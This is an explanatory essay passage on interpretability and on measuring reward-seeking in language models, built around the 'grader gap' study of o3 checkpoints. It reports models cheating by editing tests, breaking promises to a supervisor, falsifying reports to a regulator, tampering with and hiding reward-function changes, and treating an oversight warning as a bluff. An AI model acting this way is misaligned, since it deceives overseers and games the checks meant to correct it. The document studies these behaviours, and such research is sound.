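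Their clearest example of the highest level is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For 55 + 71 the total is 126, which is one full turn and 13 more steps. In simplified form, the network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is the number of turns the circle makes over the full range. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. With k = 25, those two would fall to 0.18, but 4 and 22 would score 0.998. The network combines five values of k, and only 13 scores highly on all of them. It reaches the right answer for sums it has never seen, so it has not merely memorised a table.

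The mechanisms in large models are usually less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines several parallel calculations. One estimates that the sum is around 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and another that it ends in 95. Beckmann and Queloz also describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit for the logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the statements' plausibility could override it. Finding a circuit for a rule therefore shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that its answers always follow it.

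Beckmann and Queloz would rather ask how language models understand than whether they do. They argue that people need simple rules because their working memory is small, while a model can use thousands of overlapping ones. This is a reasonable defence of the word "understanding", but it also partly supports the retrieval view, because a model that relies on many narrow rules may fail where none of them applies, even if it succeeds on most familiar problems.

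### What a circuit leaves unexplained

A circuit shows how a finished model computes an answer, but not why training produced that circuit. For addition modulo 113, the researchers could investigate this by training the network repeatedly, and they found that grokking occurred only with weight decay. Nobody can retrain a large commercial model dozens of times to test such explanations.

Tracing only the finished model also cannot show whether a circuit came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would have to trace the same computation in copies of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. If the base model already had the complete circuit and reinforcement learning only made it active more often, that would support selection, whereas missing parts in the base model would support construction.

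Two leading interpretability teams have shifted away from seeking full explanations of this kind. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how networks work. It now focuses more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because developers increasingly need to detect and investigate unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

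Researchers can still read individual steps without tracing a whole circuit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activity at a given layer into words. In their tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate results that the model used but did not write down. They call the work preliminary.

According to Lindsey, such methods are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If training improves this unwritten reasoning, a token-by-token comparison may show only a different final answer.

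## Does attributing a goal predict behaviour?

A programming model that puts text in double quotes only out of habit should keep doing so after it learns that its grader prefers single quotes, which work equally well in Python. A model that is trying to please the grader should switch. Knowing the model's goal would then help us predict behaviour that we couldn't predict from its past rewards alone.

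Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested predictions of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker in this sense. The CoinRun agent, for example, presumably earned its rewards without any idea of a grader.

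### The grader gap

To change a model's beliefs, the researchers train it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook chapters, using the ordinary next-token loss. They do this instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognise it as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

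Each experiment sets the grader against a rival authority, which is either the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers train two copies of the same model. Copy A learns that the grader prefers some feature f and that the rival prefers its opposite. Copy B learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks, and

grader gap = (rate of f in copy A) − (rate of f in copy B)

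As an example with invented numbers, let f be the use of double quotes and let the rival be OpenAI's leadership. If copy A uses double quotes in 70% of its answers and copy B in 20%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the leadership, and negative for one that followed the leadership.

A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers also measure the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)). The invented 50-point gap is about 2.2 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% is nine points but about 2.4 in log-odds.

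The two copies have the same history of rewards, so that history alone cannot predict how they will differ. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but not how AI models respond, so they give the copies no examples of such responses to imitate.

### Why one belief would not be enough

If the researchers had taught the model only that the grader prefers double quotes, the model could have used more of them without caring about the grader. A model that wanted to serve its user might have inferred that users prefer them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that the documents might also have made double quotes more salient.

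The first problem appeared in early experiments. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it wrote list comprehensions. In these experiments, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

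Because the grader and the rival have opposed preferences, the model can no longer assume that they agree. Both copies also get documents about both styles, in collections matched for length, so any extra salience should largely cancel out. But a model could still assume that the grader's preference matches some authority other than the rival named in the documents, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models.

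### Models with known dispositions

The researchers first checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points on list comprehensions.

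On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, but the training moved the gap towards users on every set. The measure therefore detected the change, but its sign alone did not always identify what the researchers had trained the model to do.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by changing the tests. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The larger rise for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's earlier impression that it had taken to cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

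This is some of the best evidence that attributing a goal can be useful. We would expect models that had learned to satisfy graders to follow a grader's taste in list comprehensions more closely, but we would have no reason to expect this of models that had only learned a trick for changing test files. However, the training on documents also had side effects. Afterwards, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model, although it still cheated more often than the original in other ways.

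### The gap during o3's training

OpenAI had already found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning went on. To see whether their behaviour also depended more on the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They averaged the results for three features of coding style over 14 kinds of task.

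The gap between the grader and each of the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The researchers put the probability of an increase above 99.9% in each case. The gaps among the other three stayed near zero and changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too. The results were less consistent on individual tasks. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%.

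Better recall could produce the same pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model always follows the grader when it recalls the documents and is unaffected by them otherwise. If it recalls them in 10% of its answers early in training and 50% later, the grader gap rises from 10 to 50 points without any change in its preference for the grader. The gap between users and the leadership stays at zero throughout if the model has no preference between them.

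The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' content more often in its reasoning, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. They therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each rival. But on the ten tasks added for this part of the study, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition, so better recall may still explain part of the increase.

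### When honesty depends on the grader

Quotation marks are morally neutral, so the researchers also taught early and late checkpoints about honesty. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In others, their preferences were reversed. The model then had to finish a coding task with a restricted tool, which it could obtain only by promising a supervisor never to use it. It broke the promise in this share of attempts:

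| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that preferred a finished task. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did with documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing. It may therefore have already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

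In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Its beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

These results come from one training run of one model, and they don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The documents about honesty also described situations much like the test with the promise, so the model did not have to work out what the grader's preference implied.

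### A model that changed its own reward

A large grader gap might suggest that models would take control of their reward if they could. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested this more directly. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The model then got access to a version of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward.

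The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. It had never been trained to do this. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never changed its reward function in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The low rate is compatible with the large gaps in o3, partly because the two studies measured different behaviour. A model that writes code has to use some kind of quotation marks, so following the grader's preference takes no extra work. To change its reward function, it has to notice the opportunity, work out how to use it and decide to do something drastic. A model may readily give graders what they like without ever trying to change its reward function. The grader gap is also compatible with Turner's argument that reward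 need not become a model's goal, because his argument is about the reward signal itself, while the gap concerns the grader's preferences.

The effects are also closer in size than they look as percentages. With no tampering in 100,000 trials, the comparison model's true rate was probably below 0.003%. The difference between 0.003% and one in 730 is about 3.8 in log-odds, while the difference between breaking a promise 9% and 87% of the time is about 4.2. Training can therefore greatly change the odds of an act that remains very rare. The tampering difference is not a grader gap for Anthropic's model, though, because it compares two kinds of training rather than two beliefs.

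Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. The company made no claim about how often its ordinary models would tamper with their rewards.

### Habits and goals in everyday use

If models always tried to satisfy a grader, they would be much less useful than they are. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not give it a meaningful score. But nostalgebraist uses the model almost every day and has not noticed it cheating.

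To explain this, nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, while flexible pursuit changes with the evidence. For example, a verbal habit that continues after the user asks the model to stop is a reflex. According to nostalgebraist, almost all the unwanted effects of reinforcement learning in everyday use are reflexes.

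One of the grader gap study's co-authors replied that many people regularly see models cheat on ordinary coding tasks. Both sides rely heavily on personal experience, and they disagree less than the exchange suggests. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and Højmark and colleagues allow that a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others. A useful claim about a model's goal therefore has to include the circumstances in which the model pursues it.

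### Reward as an end or as a means

The grader gap measures how much behaviour depends on a belief, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval in order to get something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards. The two kinds could behave very differently once a grader no longer had power over them.

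*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* investigates the same o3 training run further. The model receives an instruction to write a particular number and a hint that a different answer will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would review its reasoning if it exploited the hint, in some cases after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

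One reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such obvious cheating, so this one probably just wanted the reward. One of the experimenters replied that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating. The experimenter concluded that researchers cannot currently tell whether this model has a hidden aim or just wants the reward. Asking it does not help, because almost any question about reward makes it speculate at length about what the questioner wants to hear.

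### What a mechanistic explanation can add

Someone who prefers purely mechanistic explanations can accept all these measurements. Training on the documents changed the model's weights by ordinary gradient descent, and a complete account of those weights would predict every quotation mark without mentioning goals. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a connection in the network that makes the model more likely to produce a feature if it has learned that graders like it. The grader gap would then measure the strength of this connection.

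This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap requires a cause besides training. But nobody has a complete account of o3's weights, and a record of rewarded behaviour contains far less information than such an account would. For now, the short description "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" predicts the direction of change for quotation marks, list comprehensions and promises. Dennett's intentional stance is meant to provide this kind of prediction.

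The two descriptions could also lead to different predictions. If the model only connects named features to outputs, it should respond to the features the documents name and little else. If it pursues the grader's approval, it should also work out what the grader would like in cases the documents don't cover. For example, the documents could describe a grader that reads only the first 20 lines of a program, without mentioning what follows from this. A model pursuing its approval might then put its best work in those lines.

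Evidence from inside a model could show how the two accounts fit together. The closest evidence so far is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Anthropic translated an earlier version's internal activity into text and looked for signs of reasoning about a grader. In some coding environments these signs became more common during training, although the model almost never mentioned a grader in its own text. Most of the signs suggested only that the model expected a grade, but some suggested that it was choosing its actions to please the grader.

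To test whether this awareness of being graded affected behaviour, Anthropic compared the model's activity on a phrase about writing code with its activity on a similar phrase that mentioned a grade. It used the difference to suppress the awareness while the model worked. The model was then less likely to draw attention to its own good conduct, announce that it was following instructions or present minor decisions as matters of judgement, and its reward fell.

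However, the effects were mostly on presentation, and awareness of a grader was not the only cause. When Anthropic made the training prompts look more like real use, the same habits became less common, although awareness fell only modestly. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness. The grader gap also depends on what the model believes the grader prefers, which is different from knowing that a grader exists.

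Researchers could test for that belief using the two copies of a model that measured the gap. They would need to find the internal state that represents the grader's preference, transfer it from copy A to copy B, and check whether copy B adopted the style that copy A's grader prefers. If the same kind of transfer also changed whether the model kept its promises, and had a stronger effect late in reinforcement learning than early, "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" would describe an identifiable mechanism as well as a pattern of behaviour.
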